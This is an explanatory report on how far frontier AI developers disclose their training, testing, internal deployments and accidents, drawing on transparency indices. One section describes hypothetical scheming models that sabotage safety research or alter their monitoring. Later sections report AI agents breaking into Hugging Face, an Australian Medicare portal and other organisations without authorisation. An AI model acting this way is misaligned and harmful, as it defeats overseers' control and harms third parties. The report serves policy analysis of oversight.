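# Why AI developers disclose less under competition, and what transparency rules could do about it

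## What does it mean for an AI developer to be transparent?

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), transparency means how far people outside a developer can learn and check what it builds, how it builds it and what goes wrong. The word comes up most often about frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their staff know much that legislators, customers and independent scientists do not, including how well a new model performs at dangerous tasks. Outsiders need some of that knowledge to write sensible rules or decide how far to trust a product. But developers have reasons to withhold it, because rivals, litigants and attackers can also read whatever they publish.

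Companies produce most of the leading AI models and treat much of what they know as a trade secret. States also run AI projects, some of them military, and can classify the results. Other groups, from volunteer collectives to criminal gangs, mostly adapt models that others have released, and few answer to anyone who could demand a report.

### How developers make a model, and where information could leave

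A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. It gets its abilities from examples rather than from hand-written instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they train the model on this data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with narrower datasets and rewards for good answers, alternating between training and testing. They then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window and filters that block harmful requests. In the fifth stage, they put the system to use. Finally, they monitor how it behaves in use and update it.

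A developer can let its own engineers use a new model before anyone else does, or keep it for them alone. This is usually called internal deployment. In November 2026, Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relayed reporting by the news site Axios that some unreleased models are far more capable than the ones the public can use.

The developer could disclose information at each of these points, including where its data came from, what the model did when testers tried to make it misbehave, which filters surround the model, what the developer's own staff use it for, and what went wrong after launch. It could also disclose the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Compute is a crude measure, but lawmakers like it because they can set a threshold on it before anyone has tested the model. It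 is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and several laws set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

### What, to whom, and who can check

A disclosure is a particular piece of information that a developer gives to a particular audience. A developer can disclose a lot and still be opaque if the information is trivial, can't be trusted, or goes to people who have no use for it. So it helps to ask three questions about any claim of transparency: what does the developer disclose, to whom, and can anyone check it? The first two come from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor commissioned after vetoing an AI safety bill. The report also says that disclosures should be "available, shareable, legible, and verifiable".

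*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) groups what a developer could disclose by stage of the supply chain. The upstream stage covers the resources that go into a model, chiefly data, labour and compute. The next covers the model's own properties, including its capabilities and risks, and the downstream stage covers its uses and their effects on society. When the concern is the dangers of frontier models, the facts in dispute are usually the data and compute, the capabilities, the results of risk tests, the safeguards, developers' internal use of the models, and accidents.

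Companies publish most of their information on these matters in two kinds of document. A system card accompanies a model and describes its capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. It developed from the model card, a short document that researchers proposed in 2018 to explain what a single model is for and how to use it responsibly. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a car's engine, which can't go anywhere without a chassis and steering. A system card is supposed to cover the whole system, including its filters, tools and data connections. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, while Google publishes model cards and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes". These documents have no common format, so comparing companies is laborious.

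The other document is the safety framework, a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Some frameworks also include promises about disclosure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's commitment to publish, for major releases, the scope of its testing, its capability results and its reasons for going ahead. Since a framework covers future models, a reader can later compare it with the system card for a particular model and look for promises the developer didn't keep, to the extent that the card is accurate.

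Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) conclude in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that no single report can serve everyone. They draw on long experience with corporate sustainability reporting, and Wallace works at Partnership on AI, a non-profit that drafts disclosure recommendations for companies. They write that investors want to know about risks to a company's finances, governments about effects on society, civil society groups about harm to people, and AI researchers about technical safety. A benchmark score may be useful to a researcher but mean almost nothing to an investor.

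Some survey evidence suggests that current transparency practices serve some readers much better than others. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 ordinary users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers. All three groups wanted roughly the same things from transparency, above all accuracy and privacy. But only 28% of users said that current practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. The respondents came from an online panel and personal contacts, so the exact percentages may not be reliable. Still, the gap between users and builders is large, and a plausible explanation is that technical people write transparency documents for other technical people.

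Bommasani and colleagues would often prioritize disclosure to the public, because citizens, journalists and academics are frequently the first to notice that a technology is doing harm. They accept that some information should go only to a government agency or a certified auditor. One reason is that competitors can read anything a company publishes.

The third question is about verification, meaning a check by someone other than the developer that a disclosure is true and complete enough not to mislead. This can be difficult for training data, because a company can name the datasets it used, but an outsider with only the finished model has limited means of telling whether the list is accurate or complete. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), there are technical obstacles to any efficient audit of such claims, and developers could get around a rule that relied on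 matching runs of words between a text and the training data.

Test results have a similar weakness. Wan and colleagues found that companies publish many evaluations but often do not describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. None of the thirteen companies they scored gave adequate information about how much its training data overlapped with the tests. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a high score reflects the model's ability or the presence of the answers in its training data.

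An evaluator can verify a developer's claims by examining confidential material and publishing only a verdict. The public then has to trust the evaluator instead of the developer. How much better that is depends on the evaluator's access, independence, and freedom to publish unfavorable findings.

### Open weights, explanations and accountability

Openness and transparency are different, though people often treat them as one thing. A model's weights are the numbers inside it that training adjusts, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as capturing what the model has learned. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. This access lets researchers do things they cannot do through a company's website. But someone who downloads the weights may still not know what data the model was trained on, who tested it for dangerous abilities, or what the tests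 found. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) criticizes model cards whose safety sections give broad warnings without specifying what was tested.

The scores of Wan and colleagues support this. Open developers score higher on average, but they vary widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 out of 100, while the far more influential DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, below the mean of about 41 for all thirteen companies. Releasing weights also carries a risk that publishing a document mostly does not, because nobody can recall the weights and users can remove the safeguards.

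The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes institutional transparency, meaning what an organisation reveals about its data, methods, safety measures and decisions, from algorithmic transparency, meaning how far people can know what led a system to a given output. A loan applicant might receive a good explanation of why an AI system turned her down but learn nothing about how the developer tested the system. Conversely, a developer that disclosed all its files would leave many questions about its model's behaviour unanswered, because interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, is still immature and the developer's own staff cannot answer them either.

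Transparency leads to accountability only when a person or institution can understand the information and impose a consequence. Scholars made this point before the current models existed. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) summarises a well-known critique by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who argued that the transparency ideal confuses seeing a system with understanding it and assumes that the system will not change while people examine it. The second objection applies strongly to AI, because a developer may update a model a month after describing it in a system card. *Log Based Transparency Enhancing Technologies* (2023) reports a related argument by Etzioni, that transparency can complement regulation but cannot replace it, because citizens lack the time and resources to demand and analyse the data themselves. The same literature survey notes an exception, which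 is that open information can help citizens bypass official auditors who are corrupt.

Critics also use the term "transparency washing" for disclosure that draws attention away from the conduct that matters. Bommasani and colleagues take this objection seriously but still defend disclosure because, they argue, accountability cannot start without it. They also expect companies whose safety practices are visible and verified to compete to improve them. Hardly anyone on either side claims that publishing documents is enough. The two sides disagree about how often somebody with power will use those documents, and that varies from place to place.

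Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development* reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company misled the public and knowingly developed models without necessary safeguards. A court may reject these allegations. The attorney general's complaint cited a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Thousands of people could read about the attack, but very few of them could sue OpenAI over it.

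Governance means the arrangements that give people such powers or try to guide developers without them. It covers laws, the regulators that enforce them, voluntary commitments, and companies' own rules. The United States had all of these in late 2026. In *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Baker McKenzie lawyer Jonathan Tam describes a California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, a voluntary White House accord, and several bills in Congress that had not passed. The categories overlap. A safety framework begins as a company's internal rule, becomes a public commitment when the company publishes it, and can become legally binding if a statute requires the company to follow it.

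### Following one test result

Suppose that testers at a frontier developer give an unreleased model the code of a widely used program, and the model finds a flaw that nobody knew about and writes a working attack. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put California's law into practice, notes that models have already found and exploited previously unknown flaws in software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that an AI agent in one competition identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

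If the result stays inside the company, staff may have to add safeguards or delay the release under the safety framework. But the people who make that decision are also responsible for the launch date, and nobody outside the company will know if they find a reason to do neither.

An outside evaluator that receives the result can repeat the test, use more difficult prompts and check whether the filters stop an ordinary user from getting the same help. This could correct a developer that understates a danger to protect a launch or overstates an ability to impress customers. But sharing the result also gives one more organisation a working attack, and an evaluator that depends on the developer for its next contract may soften its findings.

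A regulator could warn the operators of hospitals and power grids, ask what safeguards are in place, and compare the result with reports from other companies. It could also leak the details, or pass them to another government agency that wants to break into foreign networks. Bommasani and colleagues think companies can share sensitive commercial information with a government at little risk if the government keeps it secure, which is a big assumption.

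Whether disclosure helps the public depends largely on how detailed it is. If a developer discloses that its model can find and exploit unknown software flaws, companies know to patch their systems faster, and customers and investors learn something about what they are buying. But criminals also learn which model is worth stealing or tricking. Publishing the attack code would help criminals immediately, and would help defenders only if they could repair the flaw first. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest publishing general facts about risks and withholding the details of a vulnerability until the people who can fix it have been notified, as is already normal practice in computer security. The difficulty remains because attackers and defenders can use the same tools, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as uncertain which side will gain more from them.

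A rival developer reading the same sentence might copy the test and discover that its own model has the same ability, which would benefit everyone. It might also take the result as proof that the ability is achievable and rush to match it.

Now suppose the testers reported the opposite in the system card, that the model gave attackers no significant help. A member of the public cannot tell whether the testers spent two months on the question or an afternoon. An evaluator with access to the model could check the finding. Any consequences would depend on whether the evaluator's contract allowed it to publish and whether any regulator had the power to delay the release.

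## How much do companies disclose, and has it fallen?

AI companies disclose little about how they build their models and more about how they test them. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, one of the few measures of disclosure that cover several years. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that companies can build many products on.) The average company scored 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported the latest score, and many people have since cited the 17-point fall as evidence that the industry is disclosing less.

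Some companies have stopped publishing information they once published, but most of the 17-point drop comes from changes in which companies the researchers scored and how they gathered the data. The scores are also getting old, since they describe models current in May 2025. No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a news report from October, still gives the 2025 figures as the latest.

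### How the researchers score a company

The Index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. For instance, does the company disclose how much compute it used for the final training run? Does it name the outside parties it hired to evaluate risks? A company gets one point for each adequate answer, whether or not anyone has verified it. All points are weighted equally, so publishing the terms of use counts as much as publishing the training compute.

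For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and asked each to write a report on its flagship model. Seven agreed, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. One company that declined said its team was too busy. The researchers wrote reports themselves for six more companies that they thought too important to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. They searched company websites, model cards and papers, with help from an AI agent. The other ten, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, got no score.

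Two researchers then scored each answer independently. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Each company received its draft score and had a week to send a first response, in which it could correct a mistake or add information. These exchanges raised the average score by almost ten points and AI21 Labs' score by 19. A score therefore depends partly on how much effort a company puts into the exercise.

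### What companies disclosed in 2025

IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, followed with 72, and AI21 Labs with 66. The best-known frontier developers scored much lower: Anthropic got 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, lists DeepSeek at 32 and Alibaba at 26. Mistral scored 18, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last place with 14.

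IBM's result shows that a company can answer nearly every question on the list and still sell its models. But IBM may have less to lose from disclosure than a developer like OpenAI, which has spent far more on its models. IBM estimated the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, which is tiny by frontier standards, and its customers are businesses that want to know what went into a model before they take on the risks of using it.

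The table gives the percentage of available points that five frontier developers earned in each of several areas, along with the average for all 13 companies.

| Area | Average | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 31% | 25% | 8% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Size and makeup of the data | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Compute | 26% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 22% | 11% |
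| Risks | 32% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Safeguards in the model | 37% | 80% | 80% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Usage data | 25% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Impact | 29% | 29% | 14% | 29% | 14% | 0% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% | 100% | 60% | 80% | 40% | 60% |

Training data and compute are among the most opaque areas. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute the final training run used, and Wan and colleagues note that developers are most secretive about the models that outsiders think used the most compute. Companies also disclose little about what happens after release. None gave detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model, although Anthropic published an analysis of one million conversations. By contrast, all 13 companies disclosed which uses they forbid.

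Companies were also more willing to publish results that make a model look good. Twelve of the 13 published tests of their model's capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release.

Transparency scores depend on which questions are asked. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions about the documentation that the EU's AI Act calls for. The average was 64%. Two of Meta's Llama 3.2 models and two of OpenAI's open-weight models each got 31 points out of 42, or 74%, though Wan and colleagues didn't score these models. The gaps between companies and between areas are more informative than Wan and colleagues' average of 41 out of 100, which doesn't mean that companies hide 59% of what matters.

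### How much of the fall is real?

The table shows eight of the nine companies that received scores in both 2024 and 2025. The score of the ninth, AI21 Labs, fell by less than ten points.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
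| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |

(One passage in the 2025 paper puts Meta's fall at 23 points. That is its fall since 2023, when it scored 54 and led the ranking.)

The average of these nine companies fell by only 5 or 6 points, from about 55 to 49. The rest of the headline fall comes from changes in the sample. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the Index in 2025 with an average of 21.5, which pulled the overall average down from 49 to 41. The five developers that left the sample had scored above average in 2024. DeepSeek and xAI may always have been this opaque, so their scores show how much the industry discloses now, but not whether any company has changed how much it discloses.

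The researchers also changed how they gathered information. In 2023 they searched for what companies had already published, but in 2024 the companies wrote their own reports and could include facts they had never made public. Each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of the rise from 37 to 58. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers wrote. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the other seven companies, the average score fell by less than two points, because large gains at IBM and Writer nearly offset the losses at the remaining five.

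A company that declines to write a report is being less transparent, so this is not just an artefact. According to Stanford CRFM, 74% of the companies contacted agreed to write one in 2024, and only 30% in 2025. But the researchers contacted a different set of companies in 2025, and some may have tired of a long questionnaire.

The indicators changed too. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition. In the 2025 edition, only nine of these are unchanged, 36 are revised versions of earlier ones and 55 are new. Many became stricter. A company could once get a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it must list the capabilities it specifically trained for in post-training. Some points became easier to earn, for example by naming only the five largest sources of a type of data. The changes probably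 lowered scores overall, so they could account for all of the small falls at Amazon, Anthropic and Google. Rescoring the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators would show how much difference the changes made.

Cases where a company stopped disclosing something are better evidence of a real decline. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the compute used to train its model (6 × 10^23 FLOP), the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words), and estimates of the energy use and carbon emissions. It disclosed none of this for its 2025 model. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its compute provider. Its system card for GPT-4 explained how reviewers and automated systems catch people who break its rules, but the card for o3, the model scored in 2025, has much less on this.

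Meta had previously said that it used 16,000 chips, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours. It published no technical report for Llama 4 and stopped disclosing the stages of training and the instructions it gives to people who create training data.

Mistral's score fell partly because its business changed. The researchers scored it in 2024 on a model that anyone could download, and in 2025 on one that customers can use only through Mistral's service. Mistral earned no points for disclosing the data, compute or other resources behind the newer model. In 2025 developers most often released notable models through an API, which lets customers use a model without having a copy of it, according to a separate annual Stanford survey reported in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026).

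Companies disclosed more in some areas, such as security. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration they would protect their model weights had published nothing about how they did so. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the Index disclosed their measures against theft, some of them because the researchers had asked.

#### The same questions for successive models

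*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) avoids the problem of changing questions by scoring 41 models or groups of models that anyone can download on the same 24 indicators, all taken from the 2025 set and all about pre-training. Ten families had more than one release in the sample, which gave 24 comparisons between consecutive releases. The score fell in 11 cases, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. In total, the later releases lost 38 points and gained 28, an average net loss of less than half a point per comparison on a 24-point scale.

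The trend differs between model families. DeepSeek fell from 6 points to 3 over six releases. Alibaba's Qwen dropped from 5 to 3 and then returned to 5, while Mistral's open models rose from 1 to 3. The totals also don't show which information a developer has stopped publishing. For the first Llama model, Meta named its data sources and gave each one's share of the training data. Llama 3.1 scored higher than Llama 2 because Meta again explained how it had processed its data, but Meta still did not list the sources.

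Islam and Zaman caution that a lost point doesn't prove that a developer deliberately withheld anything. They looked at the documents available in 2026, so older models had had more time to accumulate documentation. They also counted a point as lost if a developer kept the same practice but did not say so. Both choices could exaggerate the decline. But they could also have understated it, because they normally included a model only if it had a technical report. Their Llama series ends with 3.1, so Meta's failure to publish a report for Llama 4 doesn't lower any score. An AI model did the first round of scoring. Both authors checked it, but the second could see the first author's decisions.

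Although the audit covers no closed models, it supports the view that disclosure about training has declined somewhat, but by much less than 17 points out of 100. Disclosure was also low among the 27 entries with downloadable weights but without open training data and code. They averaged about 5 out of 24, compared with about 16 for the 14 entries whose developers shared much of their data and code.

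### From training inputs to risk tests

A modern system card can be long and detailed. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed the documentation for several models from late 2025 and found Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 the most detailed. The card covers the risks of letting the model act on its own, its performance on cyber ranges (simulated networks that it tries to break into), and reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score on a task by some trick instead of doing what its designers wanted. It also includes studies of the model's inner workings, an assessment of the model's welfare, and the tests that Anthropic's safety framework requires. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reports on tests by several outside organisations and covers biological risks, cyberattacks, deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

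The 2025 Index scores show how lopsided disclosure is. For Claude 4, an earlier model, Anthropic earned 80% of the points for safeguards and 60% for risks, but none for compute or for the size and makeup of its data. OpenAI earned the same scores in all four areas. Its disclosure seems to have been lopsided for some time. Islam and Zaman cite a 2024 study by Zhihan Xu and Eni Mustafaraj, who found that across successive GPT models, OpenAI documented limitations and uses more clearly but said less about development.

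So at Anthropic and OpenAI, disclosure has partly shifted from a model's inputs to tests of what it might do. OpenAI also discloses less overall. Meta has only cut back, losing 8 points for the resources that go into a model, 13 for the model itself and 8 for its uses. xAI's direction is less clear. It earned nothing for risks or safeguards with Grok 3, but the documentation for the later Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses. The two reviews use different standards, though. *AI Transparency Atlas* records which topics a document covers, while Wan and colleagues award points only for specific facts.

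Somebody worried about dangerous capabilities might accept less detail about data in return for more risk testing, because a cyber test is better evidence of whether a model can attack a hospital than the number of tokens in its training set. But of the 13 companies in the Index, only IBM published the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat its risk tests.

Training data also matters for safety. Many developers train a model partly on text that another company's model produced. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* calls this a "hidden heritage problem", because users who don't know about this training cannot tell whether the new model's safety behaviour, or its style of refusing requests, came from the other company's model.

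Many model cards also lack detail. *AI Transparency Atlas* examined 100 model cards and found that over 90% included the technical categories, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* found that the amount of safety language in a card depends more on the model's developer than on its popularity, so the card for a widely used model may contain very little about safety.

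Disclosure is also limited for AI agents, which companies increasingly sell. These systems carry out tasks in several steps by browsing the web, running code or operating other software. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 such products, found that only four had their own system card. A card for the underlying model is some help, but an agent with access to a customer's email can cause harm that a chatbot without that access could not, and its safeguards may be different.

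### Information that goes to private recipients

Everything above concerns what companies tell the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that both voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information to private recipients. Information about models used only inside companies is one example. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list what developers should disclose about such models. They suggest that the list could guide both public system cards and the private periodic reports that new rules in California, New York and the EU require.

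Partnership on AI reviewed more than 150 documents to see how well 13 organisations inform the public about the effects of their models after release. The leading organisations had made significant progress in sharing how people use their models, and the public now has more information than ever about usage and possible effects on jobs. The leaders had made moderate progress on reporting incidents, and the other organisations had made limited progress. Companies report AI-generated child sexual abuse material, but outsiders do not know how common other kinds of misuse are.

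Partnership on AI's findings on usage are more encouraging than those of the 2025 Index, where usage data was one of the weakest areas. The two are compatible because Partnership on AI rated the leaders separately and looked at a later period. Anthropic had already scored 60% for usage data in the Index, far above the 25% average.

A move towards private reporting would also affect how to read future editions of the Index, because it counts only public information. If a company stopped publishing a test result and sent a fuller version to a regulator, its score would fall even though the regulator had learned more. The public would be worse off unless the regulator did something useful with the result, and outsiders would struggle to find out whether it had.

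## What do outsiders learn about models used inside companies, and about accidents?

Outsiders usually learn about a new model when its developer releases it. The developer publishes a system card, customers start finding faults, and independent researchers run tests. None of this happens while only the developer's staff are using the model. Legal duties also mostly begin at release, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out, so regulators see least while the developer is still finding out what the model can do.

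That period can last for months. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) collected the few known cases. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Companies can use the wait for safety research, as OpenAI did with an early version of its Voice Engine model, so a long wait isn't always a sign of secrecy. But these examples are old, and outsiders know of them mainly because companies or their employees chose to mention them, so they can't tell whether six months is typical.

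Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep some of their best models to themselves, perhaps permanently. A model good enough to do AI research may be worth more to a company for that research than as a product. Keeping it off the market also stops rivals from using it.

Under one definition, a model is internally deployed only if nobody outside the company can use it. Charnock and colleagues use a broader definition, which also includes models already on sale if the developer uses them for "privileged tasks" such as writing training code, generating training data or running safety tests. The broader definition seems more useful, because a model on sale may have fewer restrictions and much more access when its developer's own staff use it.

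### What could go wrong before release

Developers often experiment with versions of a model that comply with every request, including harmful ones. They also have less commercial reason to add safeguards to models used by their own engineers than to public ones. An internal model may have access to the company's code, its computing clusters and the training of later models. In 2025 Stix and colleagues could only speculate about how much weaker internal safeguards were, because companies had published so little. At least one case has since been reported. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the OpenAI agent that got into an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026 was an internal model without the usual safeguards of public models.

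Stix and colleagues focus on two scenarios. In the first, a company uses AI to automate its research and loses control of the AI. The model might be scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. If it also wrote training code and did safety research, it could tamper with its own training, sabotage the research, or alter the monitoring meant to catch it.

Even a well-behaved model could speed up research so much that staff had no time to check each new system before the next one replaced it. In an example from Stix and colleagues, algorithms improve by a factor of three each year, so a developer can match last year's performance with a third of the compute. If AI systems doing research raised this factor to nine, the developer would make an ordinary year's progress in six months, because 9^(1/2) = 3.

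They call this tripling the rate of progress, but in terms of time it is a doubling, because two ordinary years would also give 3 × 3 = 9. If research went three times as fast, the yearly factor would be 27 and an ordinary year's progress would take four months. The calculation illustrates the effect of a speed-up but is not evidence that AI can produce one. A shortage of chips for experiments, for example, might hold research back however many AI researchers a company had.

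In the second scenario, a company or a few of its leaders could use a very capable internal model to gain a large advantage in cyberattacks, persuasion or intelligence analysis, and in the extreme case to seize power from an elected government. This could happen even if the model didn't misbehave. Outsiders can sometimes see a big advance coming because the developer buys more chips or builds data centres, but they might see no sign of it if the advance came from better software on chips the company already had.

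Nobody has observed either scenario. In the accidents of 2026, which were smaller and of a different kind, models under training or testing broke into outside organisations' systems. Stix and colleagues deliberately left most accidents and misuse out of their report, but secrecy matters for these too, because an Australian health agency, for example, can't ask about the safeguards on a model it doesn't know exists.

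### What developers could disclose about internal models

The table gives some of the items on the list by Charnock and colleagues, along with what a developer might lose by disclosing them.

| Category | What the developer would disclose | What it might lose |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones in areas such as cyberattack; their scores on tests of AI research skills; how much of the compute for running models inside the company goes to them | Rivals learn its strategy and may speed up |
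| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human steering; how many changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews | Rivals learn its working methods; regulators and the public may object to lax oversight |
| Safety mitigations | How it monitors and restricts the models; whether staff have tried to get a model past the monitors; results of misalignment tests | Attackers, or the models themselves, learn how to evade the safeguards |
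| Governance | Which uses it prohibits; who has access; which behaviours it watches for and how it plans to respond | Outsiders see weak internal processes; staff may avoid looking for problems that they would have to report |

Publishing the compute figure in the first row could do harm. If a developer shifted most of this compute to internal models, the figure would give outsiders early evidence that it was automating its research. Rivals would see the same evidence and might automate faster in response. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a rough summary, or giving the figures only to regulators and to evaluators bound by confidentiality. The second option seems better for this figure, because it would be far more useful to rivals than to the public.

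Other organisations need time to prepare for a large jump in a model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic disclosed such a jump in the cyber capabilities of its Mythos model before releasing the model, so commercial pressure doesn't always prevent this kind of disclosure.

The share of training pipeline changes that human experts review, in the second row, is a better candidate for publication. The pipeline is the software and data that produce the next model, so if experts check only a small share of the changes, an error or deliberate sabotage could reach later models unnoticed. Publishing the percentage would give away few trade secrets. The main harm to the company would be embarrassment, which might lead it to hire more reviewers, but might also lead it to count a quick glance as a review. The percentage would therefore be of little use without a description of the reviewing methods, which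 Charnock and colleagues also request.

Their four priorities are human review, the gap between internal and public models, the safety measures on internal models, and the behaviours a company monitors and how it plans to respond to them. They want a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of internal models changes significantly, because these models change continually and have no launch date to prompt a document.

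Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some information of this kind, though nearly all of it is self-reported. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's statements that its staff used Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development, and that the company first allowed 24 hours to test it for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic also reported that the model made its staff four times as productive on average. OpenAI has disclosed that researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases, and has described how it monitors coding agents inside the company.

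Both companies made broader claims in September 2026. Anthropic said its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. The company put the share at under 1% in February, and its own models made the ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Outsiders can't check either claim without seeing the underlying work.

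Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, wants to require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported in October that the group's framework would let the federal government see more of this practice. The proposal came while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers. The figures in Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary statements are not comparable, but a legal requirement could make companies' figures comparable if they all had to count in the same way.

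### How long did people wait to hear about the 2026 accidents?

The table covers three accidents, or sets of accidents, that became public between July and September 2026. Days run from the start of each intrusion or, for Anthropic, from the start of the earliest of three. The table can't include accidents that nobody has noticed or announced.

| Accident | Began | Developer found out | Public found out | Who told the public first |
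|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models and three organisations | April | Unclear | 30 July (91–120 days) | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August (at most 54 days) | 24 September (97 days) | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July (9 days) | 16 July (5 days) | Hugging Face |

Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* notes that OpenAI admitted this in July, so it withheld the finding for at most 11 days, which is a short delay. Late detection explains most of the earlier delay. The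 technical report followed on 26 August, 37 days after the finding, which is reasonable for a detailed investigation.

*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the breaches happened during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The public waited about as long to hear of the earliest one as it did for the Medicare incident. Without knowing when Anthropic discovered the breaches, outsiders can't tell whether the company noticed late or noticed early and kept quiet. Anthropic deserves some credit for announcing the breaches itself, but it did so two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, when AI agents breaking into other companies' systems was already news.

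#### The 97 days of the Medicare case

The Medicare incident is easier to reconstruct because the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament in November. OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model to research spending on medicines. On 19 June, Australian time, the model got into a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public data. The portal holds aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. OpenAI's models also accessed systems at three other Australian agencies without authorisation.

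Information Age's timeline shows that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public 14 days after that, on 24 September.

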